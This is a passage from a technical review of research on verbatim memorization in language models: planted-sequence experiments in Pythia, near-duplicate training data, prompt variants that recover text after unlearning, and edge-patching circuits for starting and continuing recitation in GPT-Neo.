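The experiments on idioms and on GPT-Neo's paragraphs compare text that a model happened to memorize with text that it didn't, and the two usually also differ in genre and predictability. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting new text in the training data of Pythia models, so they could compare a model that had seen a passage with a nearly identical model that hadn't. They conclude that no single word or internal vector triggers recitation, and that the model produces many of the recited words by ordinary language modeling. The evidence that recall doesn't depend on one fixed cue is good. Whether the cue has much to do with meaning is less clear, and the results don't rule out that a few layers store much of the text.

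### Two models from one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Pythia's developers released many of them, along with the training data in its original order. Huang and colleagues trained two models further from the same checkpoint. The control model continued on the original data, while the treatment model continued on the same data with a planted sequence replacing a training example at regular intervals. If only the treatment model can then recite the planted text, the planted copies must be the cause, because both models are tested on the same text and their training was otherwise almost the same.

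The researchers collected 100 sequences of 256 tokens each from material published after 2020, when the Pile's coverage ends. The sources were Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, quotations from novels, and code in three new programming languages. None of the sequences shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. They then made a second set of 100 by randomly shuffling the tokens within each sequence.

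Most of the experiments planted each sequence once in every 50,000 or 10,000 training examples. At the lower rate, the smallest model (160 million weights) was trained on each sequence 40 times over 2 million examples. Each run contained only four to ten planted sequences, which made up less than 0.04% of its data, so they could hardly affect the model's general ability.

To measure recall, the researchers prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a planted sequence and let it generate 64 tokens by greedy decoding. They then recorded the longest exact match starting at the first generated token. They skipped any prompt that already contained the first eight tokens of the true continuation, because the model could have copied them. This measure is more lenient than the fifty-token test, which uses only one prompt per passage.

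The further training differed from Pythia's original training in ways that probably made memorization easier. The researchers used batches of 128 examples for the 160M model and 40 for the 2.8B model, instead of 1,024, so each planted sequence had more influence on the update that included it. They also shortened the training window from 2,048 tokens to 256, the length of a planted sequence. Every copy therefore began at the first position of the window, like the book excerpts that Xu and colleagues' models recited well only from the beginning. The measure doesn't show whether recall here depended on position in the same way, because it takes the best result from prompts all over the sequence.

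### Shuffled text and single exposures

Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the planted text, and the 2.8B model memorized more than the 160M model even though it saw the text half as many times. A model that already predicts text well evidently needs less training to learn a new passage exactly.

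The shuffled sequences test the idea that a model finds a passage by an unusual combination of words, like the rare-word signature that Stoehr and colleagues proposed for GPT-Neo. If so, a shuffled sequence should be at least as easy to identify as the original, because it contains the same rare words in combinations that occur nowhere else. But when the researchers planted sequences once per 50,000 examples, the models memorized less of the shuffled text than of the original, except for the 2.8B model trained from the 10,000-step checkpoint. The gap narrowed when the sequences appeared five times as often.

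A unique identifier is therefore not enough for recall, but it could still be part of the process, because the model must also produce the right words after identifying the passage. Suppose that before planting, the correct next word has a probability of 1 in 30 in the original text and 1 in 30,000 in the shuffled version. To reach even odds, training must multiply the odds by about 29 for the original and about 30,000 for the shuffled version. On a logarithmic scale, the shuffled version needs about three times as large a change. The model could identify both passages equally well and still recite less of the shuffled one. This fits the researchers' observation that perplexity (e raised to the average loss) fell faster during training for the memorized shuffled sequences than for the originals. The model was learning more from each exposure to the shuffled sequences, but it needed a larger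 total change to recite them.

The models memorized very little from a single exposure. The researchers planted a sequence in one batch, trained for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps. With batches of 128, even the 6.9B model recited an average of at most 12 ± 3.7 tokens of the original sequences and only about 5 tokens of the shuffled ones. The learning rate was about twice that of the original training, which should have made memorization easier.

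Some passages appear to contradict this, because a model recites them although they occur only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest 6% of the passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized and classed 54% of them as templates, 21% as variants of other text in the data, 17% as number series or other repeating patterns, and 8% as combinations of common patterns. *What is verbatim memorization?*, Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the study, gives the example of a list of liver enzymes with their abbreviations spelled out. The list occurs once in the Pile, but a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on it could already write it word for word.

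### Which recited words depend on the prefix

The trigger experiment uses activation patching. While the model recites a planted sequence, the researchers replace the residual stream at one prefix position and one layer with a vector from a run on random text from the Pile, then check whether the next recited token stays the same. They repeat this for every combination of position and layer, which gives 240 combinations for a 20-token prefix in the 12-layer 160M model.

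For each location, the researchers record how often a random replacement changes the next token. The dependency score of a recited token is the highest of these rates. If a prefix has only three locations, and replacing them changes "thank" in 0%, 5% and 80% of attempts, the score of "thank" is 0.8. The researchers also count the locations where more than 10% of replacements change the token, which gives one dependency in this example.

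The preprint's formula for the score doesn't match this description. It is written as

1 − (highest share of replacements that leave the token unchanged),

which would be 0 in the example, because replacing the first location never changes the word. The accompanying text explains that the first recited token always has a score of 1, since the vector at the end of the prefix after the last layer directly determines it. That is true only if "highest" is replaced by "lowest". The formula for counting dependencies has a similar problem, and makes sense only if the rate it uses is the share of replacements that change the token.

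Huang and colleagues ran the test on 50 planted sequences in the 160M model, some shuffled, and checked the pattern on 50 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized during normal training. Many recited tokens didn't depend on any single location in the prefix, and such tokens became more common as the recitation went on. Their example is the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which ends "thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on the name "Dursley" near the start of the sentence, but "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", which the model has just produced.

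The dependencies often followed grammar. For instance, an object depended on the verb before it, and a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. In sequences without a clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer tokens. This gives some independent support to the idea that rare words help a model identify a passage, although the experiment doesn't show which attention heads use them.

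The researchers infer that the model memorizes only some of the tokens and fills in the rest with its general knowledge of language. "Much" after "thank you very" is a convincing example, since any competent model of English would predict it. But a recited token can also be independent of the original prefix because the model is now using the tokens it has already recited to recall the next one. Pythia models can recite many memorized passages from a prefix of 16 tokens or fewer. If a model always identifies a passage from the last 16 tokens, the original prefix no longer matters by the 17th recited token. The score is then 0, even though the model is recalling the passage in the same way as before. To separate these explanations, we would have to check whether the control model can also predict the tokens that don't depend on the prefix.

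Replacing one location at a time, like ablating one head at a time, can miss a dependence on duplicated information. If "Dursley" and "Privet Drive" are each enough to identify the novel, a word that depends heavily on the prefix as a whole could still have a low score.

In this test, Huang and colleagues found no location where replacing the vector disrupted every later word. This rules out one simple account of recitation, in which the model processes the prefix, forms a vector containing the whole continuation, and then produces the words from that vector one by one.

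### What the middle layers add

Most recited tokens that depended on the prefix did so through middle-layer vectors. The 160M model still had about one dependency per token at layer 4, and the *Harry Potter* example shows a dependency at "Dursley" as late as layer 9. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that recall depends on abstract features of the text, such as a name belonging to a *Harry Potter* character, rather than on the words themselves.

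The depth of a dependency can't establish whether the model is using the exact word or something more abstract. If replacing the vector at "Dursley" after layer 9 changes the next word, then some later layer must still read information from that position. But each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so the vector after layer 9 may still identify the exact word. An attention head in layer 10 could be reading only that the word is "Dursley".

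Changing the words of the prompt is a more direct test. Huang and colleagues gave Pythia 6.9B altered versions of the same *Harry Potter* sentence, cut off after "they were", and many of them still produced "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The model recited this ending when the prompt moved the Dursleys to Oak Street, when it replaced them with the Slytherins of number twenty-one, and when it had "The Dursley family" being "pleased to declare" instead of "proud to say". Replacement words with a related meaning were generally more likely than random ones to preserve the recitation, although the paper gives no rates.

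The phrase "distributed abstract state" is based on these results. "Distributed" means the trigger is spread over several positions, and different recited words can depend on different positions. "Abstract" means the trigger consists of features the network computes from the prompt, which several wordings can produce. If so, recall can't require an exact match with one word or phrase, and a filter that blocks one known prompt will miss others that have the same effect.

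The idea is compatible with a specialized attention head, because the model has to combine information from several words before that information can affect the next word. The trigger is a pattern in the model's activations, and many different patterns could act on the same small set of weights, so the memory need not be spread over the whole network.

The altered sentences also include some failures that are hard to explain by meaning. When the researchers changed only "Dursley" to "Weasley", another family in the novels, the model wrote that the couple were expecting their first child. When they also replaced "of number four" with "residing at four", it recited the original ending. Changing "proud" to "glad" stopped the recitation, although "pleased to declare" had not. If recall depended mainly on similarity of meaning, the smaller changes should have disrupted it less.

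### Near-copies in the training data

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that memorization depends far more on shared words than on shared meaning. They call this memory "predominantly syntactic rather than semantic", using "syntactic" to mean the overlap of tokens between two texts, not grammatical structure. They varied the text that a model trains on, whereas Huang and colleagues varied the prompt after training.

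They planted synthetic passages of 100 tokens in the training data of four models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, along with altered copies of the same passages. They measured memorization with membership inference, a test that uses the model's token probabilities to guess whether a passage was in the training data. The more strongly a model has memorized its training passages, the more reliably the test separates them from unseen ones. They then compared altered copies with exact ones:

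ρ = (number of exact copies with the same effect) / (number of altered copies).

If ten altered copies make a passage as easy to detect as 6.5 exact copies would, ρ is 0.65. A value of 1 means altering the copies made no difference, and 0 means the altered copies made the passage no easier to detect.

The results below are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. "Plausible" replacements come from the ten words that another language model considered most likely in that place.

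| Change to each copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.52 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Plausible replacements helped somewhat, but replacing five more tokens cancelled the advantage. Paraphrases contributed no more than copies containing 20 random words. Those that kept more of the original wording contributed more. GPT-4o's paraphrases preserved an average of 29 of the original four-token sequences, while Llama's preserved about eight.

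The order of the tokens also mattered. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled blocks of text so that 10% of all token pairs were in the wrong order, ρ fell to about 0.53. Even with blocks of ten tokens and half of the pairs reversed, ρ was still 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same blocks were scattered separately through the training data. The models had therefore learned something about which blocks belong together, apart from their order.

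The value for paraphrases is low partly because the experiment measures exact recall, and a paraphrase changes the words the model must predict as well as the words before them. If the original has "the reporter resigned" and the copy has "the journalist resigned", training on the copy makes "journalist" more likely where exact recall requires "reporter". So a model could represent the two sentences almost identically and still gain little from one when it has to reproduce the other. A researcher could test whether meaning helps to trigger recall by paraphrasing only the first half of each training copy.

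The results therefore don't directly contradict those of Huang and colleagues, but they suggest another explanation for the *Harry Potter* examples. A model trained on many near-copies of a sentence learns to continue several wordings in the same way, even if it relies entirely on the words they share. Near-copies are common in real data. SlimPajama is a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Shilov and colleagues searched 5% of it and estimated that, across the whole dataset, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average about 4,000 others within 14 edits. Wikipedia articles on French communes, for example, follow one template with different names and figures.

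The training data may well contain variants of the opening of *Harry Potter*, because people quote and parody it so often. Huang and colleagues planted only identical copies of each sequence, so their sequences are better for testing prompts that substitute similar words. However, the substitution examples that the paper shows all come from the models' ordinary training data.

Larger models may rely more on meaning. Shilov and colleagues note that they studied small models and continued training existing ones instead of training from scratch. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates in training. That finding concerns how much a model gains from redundant data, and it may not apply to recitation. For example, a translation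 of a novel could teach a model the plot without making it better at reciting the English text.

### Recovering passages after unlearning

Huang and colleagues also used varied prompts to check whether unlearning removes memorized text. They took 90 passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized and applied three unlearning methods to each. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the passage a higher loss. Sparse fine-tuning, a method from Stoehr and colleagues, updates only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning removes the 0.1% of neurons that seem most important for the passage.

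After unlearning, the researchers tested the model with the original 50-token prefix and roughly 1,000 variants. Some variants started later in the passage or included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. In others, they replaced a single word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens the model still recited correctly, using the best result among the variants of each kind.

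| Method | Original prefix | Best shifted prefix | Best prefix with a changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the model could still recite 22% of passages in full when given the original prefix and 56% when given the variants. Pruning was more robust, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when the prompt changed.

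The comparison is between one attempt and the best of about 1,000, which gives the variants a large advantage. If each variant had a 0.1% chance of recovering a passage, independently of the others, at least one of 1,000 would succeed 63% of the time. The best result is the right one to report for privacy, because an attacker can also try many prompts. The share of variants that succeeded, and whether similar words did better than random ones, would be more useful for understanding the mechanism.

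One published example is a notice that California courts print on unpublished opinions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model recited the first part correctly but went wrong after "rule 8.", in the middle of a rule number. When the researchers extended the prompt just past that point, the model completed the rest word for word, so unlearning had disrupted the recitation at one step without erasing the text that followed.

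Another variant of the same notice replaced "NOT TO BE" at the beginning with "stay", which has a different meaning, and the model again recited the whole continuation. In a third example, the passage is a data file, and the prompt changed digits in a hexadecimal code, which have no meaning to preserve. The model still correctly completed a different code, whose first digits the prompt had left unchanged. These recoveries show that unlearning had suppressed each passage mainly for the exact prompt used in training. They don't support the idea that the prompt's meaning triggers recall, because changes that ignored meaning worked as well.

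### Exchanging internal states between the two models

Huang and colleagues also used the paired models to test how much of a recitation depends on weights that changed when the model learned the passage. They gave both models the same prefix and copied internal vectors from the treatment model into the control model, which had not been trained on the planted text. If the control model then produced a memorized token, its own weights must have been sufficient to compute that token from the copied vectors.

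They studied 2,000 recited tokens from 120 sequences in the 160M models. The control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly on its own, so about a quarter of the recited text required no memory of the passage. The share is probably higher for ordinary text, because some of the 120 sequences were shuffled. They excluded the tokens that the control model predicted correctly and applied the swaps to the rest.

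Copying vectors between two models works only if both use them in the same way. To check that they do, the researchers replaced the control model's residual stream with the other model's after the last layer, where only the final readout remains. The control model then produced the memorized token 85% of the time, so the vectors were mostly interchangeable.

To test an individual MLP block, they made three versions of the swap at all positions of the prefix. Every version copied the residual stream that enters the layer and the output of the layer's attention heads. What differed was the treatment of the MLP block:

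- **None:** the control model's block works from its own original input.
- **In:** the control model's block receives the treatment model's input and processes it with its own weights.
- **Out:** the researchers also copy the output of the treatment model's block, so the control model's block does no work.

They then calculated

R = (success with In − success with None) / (success with Out − success with None).

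Suppose the control model produces the next memorized token in 10% of cases with None, 40% with In and 60% with Out. The treatment model's MLP output adds 50 percentage points, and the control model's block adds 30 when given the same input, so R is 30/50, or 60%. A high R means the control model's block can do most of its part of the recitation without having trained on the passage. The researchers tested the attention heads of each layer in the same way.

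R was above 50% for most attention and MLP layers, but only about 30% for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention heads in layers 1 and 4, counting from zero. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorized information, but they emphasize that even there, the control model's weights could partly perform the same function. They conclude that recitation is closely tied to general language modeling and that the memorized information would be hard to isolate.

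The ratio R is better evidence about each layer separately than about the network as a whole, because the input that the researchers copy into a layer already contains everything the treatment model's earlier layers have added. If only layer 1 had learned the passage and had written a strong signal for the next word into the residual stream, every later layer in the control model would receive that signal and could pass it on with ordinary weights. R would then be low in layer 1 and high in every other layer.

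The measured values suggest something between this extreme and an even spread. If the other layers had learned nothing about the passages, R should have been close to 100% there, unless the two models use the vectors in slightly different ways. But the models had the same weights until their last stretch of training, so most layers should still function similarly even if many had changed a little. The lowest values are in the first five of 12 layers, which agrees with the concentration of gradients in GPT-Neo's lower layers and with Eichin and colleagues' measurements during Pythia's training. The agreement is more convincing because these three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

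The swaps could make the control model produce one or two memorized tokens in a row, but almost never four. Huang and colleagues see this as further evidence that the memory is distributed across tokens. We would also expect this result if the memory is in the weights and the model uses it again for each word. The swap changes only the prefix, so after the first generated token the control model has to process the new positions with weights that have never learned the passage. For swaps after the last layer, the control model can only get later tokens right by guessing, because no later position reads that layer's output. Still, the result confirms that the prefix doesn't contain a ready-made continuation.

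### Learning a passage without changing the attention heads

In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues varied which weights could change while the 160M model trained on the planted text. They trained only the MLP blocks (35% of the model's weights) in one version, only the attention heads (17%) in another, and all the weights in a third.

When a sequence appeared once per 50,000 examples, neither restricted model could memorize it. At once per 10,000, the model with frozen attention heads recited 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the unrestricted model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the MLP blocks are strictly necessary for memorization, while the model can largely reuse attention mechanisms from its earlier training.

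"Strictly necessary" is too strong, because the MLP blocks have twice as many weights as the attention heads. A fairer test would train equal numbers of weights in each. The unrestricted model could also change its embeddings, which make up most of the remaining 48% of the weights, so frozen attention may not be the only reason the restricted model recited less. The experiment shows where a model can store a passage when it has no alternative, but in normal training it may store the passage elsewhere. The low values of R for the attention heads in layers 1 and 4 suggest that those heads do learn something about the planted text when they are free to change.

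A head's attention pattern can change even when its weights are frozen, because its queries and keys depend on the residual stream, which MLP blocks in earlier layers can modify. For example, training could change an MLP block in layer 1 so that it alters the vector at "Dursley" and a frozen head in layer 4 attends more to that token during the recitation.

The experiment is nevertheless good evidence that a model doesn't need new attention weights for each passage it memorizes. A head that already attends to rare words in all kinds of text could help with recall while the MLP blocks learn what follows.

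## Circuits for starting and for continuing a recitation

Huang and colleagues found that many recited words no longer depended on the original prefix once the recitation was under way. A model may therefore need some connections only to start a memorized passage and others to continue it. Lasy and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds in GPT-Neo 125M, the model that Stoehr and colleagues had studied. They searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that can reproduce a behaviour.

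One circuit with 0.43% of the model's connections controlled whether a recitation started, and another with 0.04% controlled whether it continued. The larger circuit also worked for continuing, but the smaller one worked poorly for starting. The circuits had large effects on the next token, but much of the difference between the two circuits could come from how the researchers paired their prompts, and neither circuit is clearly specific to memorized text.

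### Finding the token that decides

Lasy and colleagues applied the fifty-token test to about 16 million passages from the Wikipedia part of the Pile. GPT-Neo reproduced the whole continuation for 4,047 of them, or 0.025%. The researchers then shortened each prefix until the model's output no longer matched the training text.

The researchers measured the departure by BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many of the short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference text, here the true continuation. Unlike exact match, BLEU drops only slightly for a single wrong token. The researchers called the place where BLEU dropped sharply, with 0.3 as the threshold, a divergence point.

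One shortened prefix ends with the statement that Franz Beckert "competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics." The Wikipedia article continues with a references heading and the category "1907 births". GPT-Neo instead writes that Beckert was born in Berlin, and its continuation has a BLEU score of 0.02.

At a divergence point, the model continues reciting if the prompt includes the next token of the training text, but writes something else if the prompt includes the model's own top prediction instead. Models behave similarly when answering questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer, which fixed between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens.

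### Two kinds of paired prompts

Activation patching needs pairs of prompts that lead to different outputs. Lasy and colleagues made one set of pairs for the token where a recitation would begin and another for the token after it. The examples below leave out the dates in the biographies.

| Task | Prompt from the memorized passage | Paired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | "Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer" (the model predicts "who", but the training text has a full stop) | "Seong Nak-gun is a South Korean sprinter" (the model predicts a full stop) |
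| Continuing | "Marek is a Polish weightlifter." (the model predicts "He", as in the training text) | "Marek is a Polish weightlifter who" (the model predicts "competed") |

In a starting pair, the second prompt comes from a passage that the model has not memorized, but the model's top prediction for it is the token that comes next in the memorized passage. Among such passages, the researchers chose the one closest in meaning to the memorized passage, as measured by the model's embeddings. Copying activations from the sprinter prompt into the fencer prompt should change the prediction from "who" to a full stop, and the model could then recite the rest of the fencer's biography.

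This is an indirect way to study how a recitation starts. Without intervention, the model gets the fencer prompt wrong, so the experiment doesn't capture a recitation that begins by itself. The activations from the sprinter prompt contain no memory of the fencer's biography. They can only supply whatever makes the model end the sentence after "sprinter", which could be ordinary knowledge of how such sentences are written.

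The two prompts in a continuing pair differ only in their last token. One ends with the token from the training text, and the other ends with the token the model predicts instead. Comparing them is meant to identify the connections that make the model continue differently after, for example, a full stop than after "who".

The paper calls the prompts in the middle column "clean" and their partners "corrupted". Noising patches activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean one, and denoising does the reverse. In the continuing task, noising blocks the recitation and denoising restores it. In the starting task, noising instead promotes the memorized token, because the corrupted prompt is the one that leads to it.

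### Scoring every connection

Each component takes the residual stream as its input. An edge is one term of that running total, the contribution of one earlier component u to the input of one later component v. Patching an edge replaces only this term. If zᵤ is the output of u on the prompt under study and zᵤ′ is its output on the paired prompt, then

input to v = (sum of zᵤ over the unpatched edges) + (sum of zᵤ′ over the patched edges).

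GPT-Neo 125M has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Testing them one by one would take more than 32,000 runs for every pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) explains. The estimate is the size of the change multiplied by a slope:

estimated effect = (zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · (gradient of L with respect to the input of v).

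For the starting task, Lasy and colleagues set L, the quantity of interest, to either the memorized token's logit or that logit minus the logit of the token the model had predicted. For the continuing task, they set L to the negative of the memorized token's logit.

Like other gradient scores, this estimate can miss components that the output depends on, a problem also noted in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing models' knowledge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* therefore introduced a version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Lasy and colleagues used five points.

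Suppose an edge contributes 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other. The outcome rises by 3 as the contribution goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Patching the edge from 4 to 0 would lower the outcome by 3, but the slope at 4 is zero, so the simpler method estimates no effect. The slope is 3 at 0.8 and zero at 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The average of these five slopes is 0.6, and multiplying it by 4 gives an estimated drop of 2.4, much closer to the true drop of 3.

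The researchers ranked the edges by these scores and searched for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that was at least 85% faithful. Faithfulness compares the effect of patching the circuit with the effect of patching everything:

faithfulness = (change when only the circuit's edges are patched) / (change when all edges are patched).

The researchers thus use the estimates only to select edges, and they evaluate the resulting circuit by actually patching it. Random sets of edges had a faithfulness close to zero, but this is a weak control because few of the 32,491 edges are likely to noticeably affect any given prediction.

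### The sizes of the circuits

The 141-edge circuit for starting had a faithfulness of 0.95, measured by how far the logit of the memorized token (the full stop) exceeds that of the predicted token ("who"). That lead can grow because the full stop's logit rises or because the logit of "who" falls. When the researchers measured only the memorized token's logit, they needed 1,923 or 3,769 edges, depending on which L they used to rank them. The reverse, restoring the model's normal prediction, took 1,923 or 5,614 edges. The researchers consider circuits with more than 5% of the edges too noisy, so their later tests use only the smaller ones. The 141-edge circuit's share of the model's edges, 0.43%, is therefore the most favourable of several measurements.

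When Lasy and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of prompts for which a given token ranks first, 14 edges were enough either to block or to restore the continuation of a recitation. When they measured the memorized token's logit instead, they needed 78 edges to block it and 141 to restore it. They were sceptical of a 14-edge circuit and suggest that it may be only a critical part of a larger mechanism. They report how many edges each circuit has but not which ones, so their results can't be compared with the evidence that lower layers matter most.

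### Transfer between the two tasks

The starting circuit worked very well on the continuing task. GPT-Neo normally ranked the memorized token first for 97.35% of the prompts from memorized passages. When the researchers patched the 141 edges with activations from the paired prompts, this fell to 12.93%, which the main text of the paper gives as 12%. Patching all the edges gave 13.26%, so the faithfulness is

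(97.35 − 12.93) / (97.35 − 13.26) = 1.00.

Before patching, the model ranked the memorized token first for 97.35% of prompts and the token from the other branch first for 12.69%. These add up to 110%, so the two branches must have the same next token in at least 10% of the pairs. No patch could switch the model from one branch's token to the other's in those pairs, so the remaining 13% doesn't mean that some recitations survived.

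But the patched model produced the second branch's token for only 61.37% of prompts, compared with 94.5% when all the edges were patched. For at least a quarter of the prompts, it produced neither that token nor the memorized one. The faithfulness of 1.00 reflects only the loss of the memorized token.

The continuing circuits did worse on the starting task. In the unpatched model, the memorized token's logit was on average 1.36 below the predicted token's. Patching every edge raised it to 4.32 above. Patching only the top 14, 78 and 141 edges from the continuing task raised it to 0.98, 2.02 and 2.77 above, giving a faithfulness of 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73.

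Even these scores overstate the circuits' performance, because the full stop can overtake "who" when both become less likely. Adding the memorized token's lead to the published log-probability of the predicted token gives the memorized token's own log-probability. It was −6.91 (about 0.1%) in the unpatched model, −8.65 (about 0.02%) with the 141-edge circuit and −20.84 (roughly one in a billion) with the 14-edge one, so some third token must have become the most likely. The exact values may not be reliable, since the same table implies a typical probability of just 0.4% for the unpatched model's top prediction, which is very low for a choice between "who" and a full stop. But the memorized token clearly became less likely, which supports the claim that these circuits can't start a recitation.

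Lasy and colleagues conclude that the starting circuit can both detect memorized content and control its use, while the continuing circuits mainly handle what comes next. A simpler explanation is the design of the prompt pairs. The prompts in a continuing pair are identical except for the last token. GPT-Neo's attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, so all the vectors before the last position are identical too, and patching them changes nothing. A circuit for this task therefore only has to transmit the effect of the last token.

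The prompts in a starting pair differ in the name, the dates and often the last word. A circuit for starting a recitation therefore has to transmit differences from many positions, including the last. Even if the model had memorized none of the passages, we would expect this circuit to work on both the starting and continuing tasks, and a circuit that transmits only the last token to fail on the starting task.

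This would also explain how a continuing circuit can be so small. If the model uses the athlete's name, which is the same in both prompts, to recite the rest of the biography, the comparison can't reveal the edges that carry the name. The 14 edges show how one token redirects the model, which is a much smaller task than keeping a recitation going. The test also covered only the next token, so we don't know whether the model returned to the memorized text a few words later.

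### Blocking and inducing recitation in other kinds of text

Lasy and colleagues then tested both circuits on continuing pairs from three other parts of the Pile: GitHub code, Enron emails, and Common Crawl web pages. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the memorized token ranked first.

| | GitHub | Enron emails | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized path, unpatched | 77.6 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
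| Other path, unpatched | 9.9 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| Blocking with the 14-edge circuit | 10.2 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Blocking with the 141-edge circuit | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Inducing with the 14-edge circuit | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| Inducing with the 141-edge circuit | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.4 |

Both circuits blocked the memorized token in all three kinds of text about as well as patching every edge did. They were much less successful at inducing it. The 14-edge circuit barely raised its rate in emails, and the 141-edge circuit produced it for about half the prompts. (The text of the appendix gives lower numbers for inducing, such as 8.15% for Common Crawl, but its own table lists those as rates for the other branch's token.)

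The paper nevertheless reports high faithfulness for inducing, because it calculates the score from the disappearance of the other branch's token. On Common Crawl, the 14-edge circuit cut that token's rate from 82.3% to 8.2%. Patching all the edges would have cut it to 4.8%, so the faithfulness is 0.96. If we use the memorized token instead, it is

(23.8 − 5.2) / (90.5 − 5.2) = 0.22.

The researchers infer that preventing recitation relies on general mechanisms, while inducing it depends more on the context. Part of this difference arises because almost any serious disturbance will stop a given token from ranking first, whereas very few changes will put a given token ahead of 50,000 others. After the 14-edge patch on Common Crawl, the model produced neither the memorized token nor the other branch's token for at least 77% of prompts. On GitHub, the figure was at least 53%. In these cases,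 the patch seems to have disrupted the prediction rather than redirected the model to a different continuation.

Even on Wikipedia text, where the researchers had found the circuits, the 141-edge circuit only partly induced recitation. It raised the rate of the memorized token from 13.3% to 68.9%, or 66% of the possible increase. In the other three kinds of text, it achieved somewhat less, 48–59%.

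Testing what blocking does to ordinary text would be more informative. If the 141 edges are specific to recitation, patching them should have much less effect on continuing pairs made from passages the model has never seen. Lasy and colleagues didn't run this test. Their success with code, emails and web pages may mean that they found a general mechanism for recitation, but a general mechanism for using the latest token would transfer just as well.

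### Zeros, averages and templates

The researchers also replaced the activations with zeros or with averages over many prompts, and neither circuit performed well. For the continuing circuit, the rate of the memorized token dropped to between 0% and 0.05%, below the 13% that would remain if the model had only switched to the other branch. The model must have stopped producing even the tokens that both branches share, so the low rate probably reflects general damage rather than successful blocking. Lasy and colleagues also note this known risk of ablation.

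In the starting circuit, copying activations from the paired prompts turned the full stop's average deficit of 1.36 logits against "who" into a lead of 4.1. Replacing the activations with zeros gave a lead of 1.04, and replacing them with averages over the memorized prompts gave 2.36. Neither replacement contains anything from the sprinter's biography, yet both put the full stop ahead. A good part of the circuit's effect must therefore come from removing support for "who", which leaves the full stop ahead without any added support.

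The tokens themselves are a further reason for doubt. In the published examples, the tokens that determine whether the model recites are a full stop, "at" and "field". All three are common in short biographies of athletes, and choosing between them doesn't obviously involve recall. In one continuing pair, the model correctly predicts "hockey" after "a Pakistani field" in the memorized text about Fazalur Rehman, as any competent model of English would. The later part of such an article can be almost as predictable, because a category like "1907 births" follows from the birth date at the beginning.

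Therefore, the model may not have memorized all 4,047 passages individually. Some may resemble the templates that Huang and colleagues found among Pythia's rarest recitations. A good check for GPT-Neo would be to build the same pairs from biographies written after the Pile and see whether the circuits have the same size and effects.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives some reason to expect the circuits for memorization and ordinary prediction to overlap. It applied the simpler version of edge attribution patching to models that had memorized incorrect answers in their training data. The circuit for answering new questions correctly was often contained in the circuit for reproducing the memorized errors. Reproducing these errors is very different from reciting Wikipedia, but the result shows that a memorization circuit can consist partly of components the model also uses for other tasks.

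The circuits may also depend on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the data for three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and ran EAP-IG again each time. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, was 0.56. Two circuits of 141 edges with that overlap would share about 101 edges. With some settings, circuits in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the typical one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Lasy and colleagues do not report such a measurement.

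Averaging over passages can also hide differences in how the model recites them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average each edge's score over all the examples and return a single circuit, without checking whether the model handles the examples in the same way. If GPT-Neo recites sports biographies in one way and passages about medieval counts in another, these methods will still return one circuit for both. Lasy and colleagues think distinct mechanisms may produce what looks like one behaviour across the four parts of the Pile.

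Finally, they studied only one small model. They warn that larger models might recite in more complicated ways or spread the process over different components, and they recommend confirming the circuits by direct patching.

### A fragile trigger and a diffuse store

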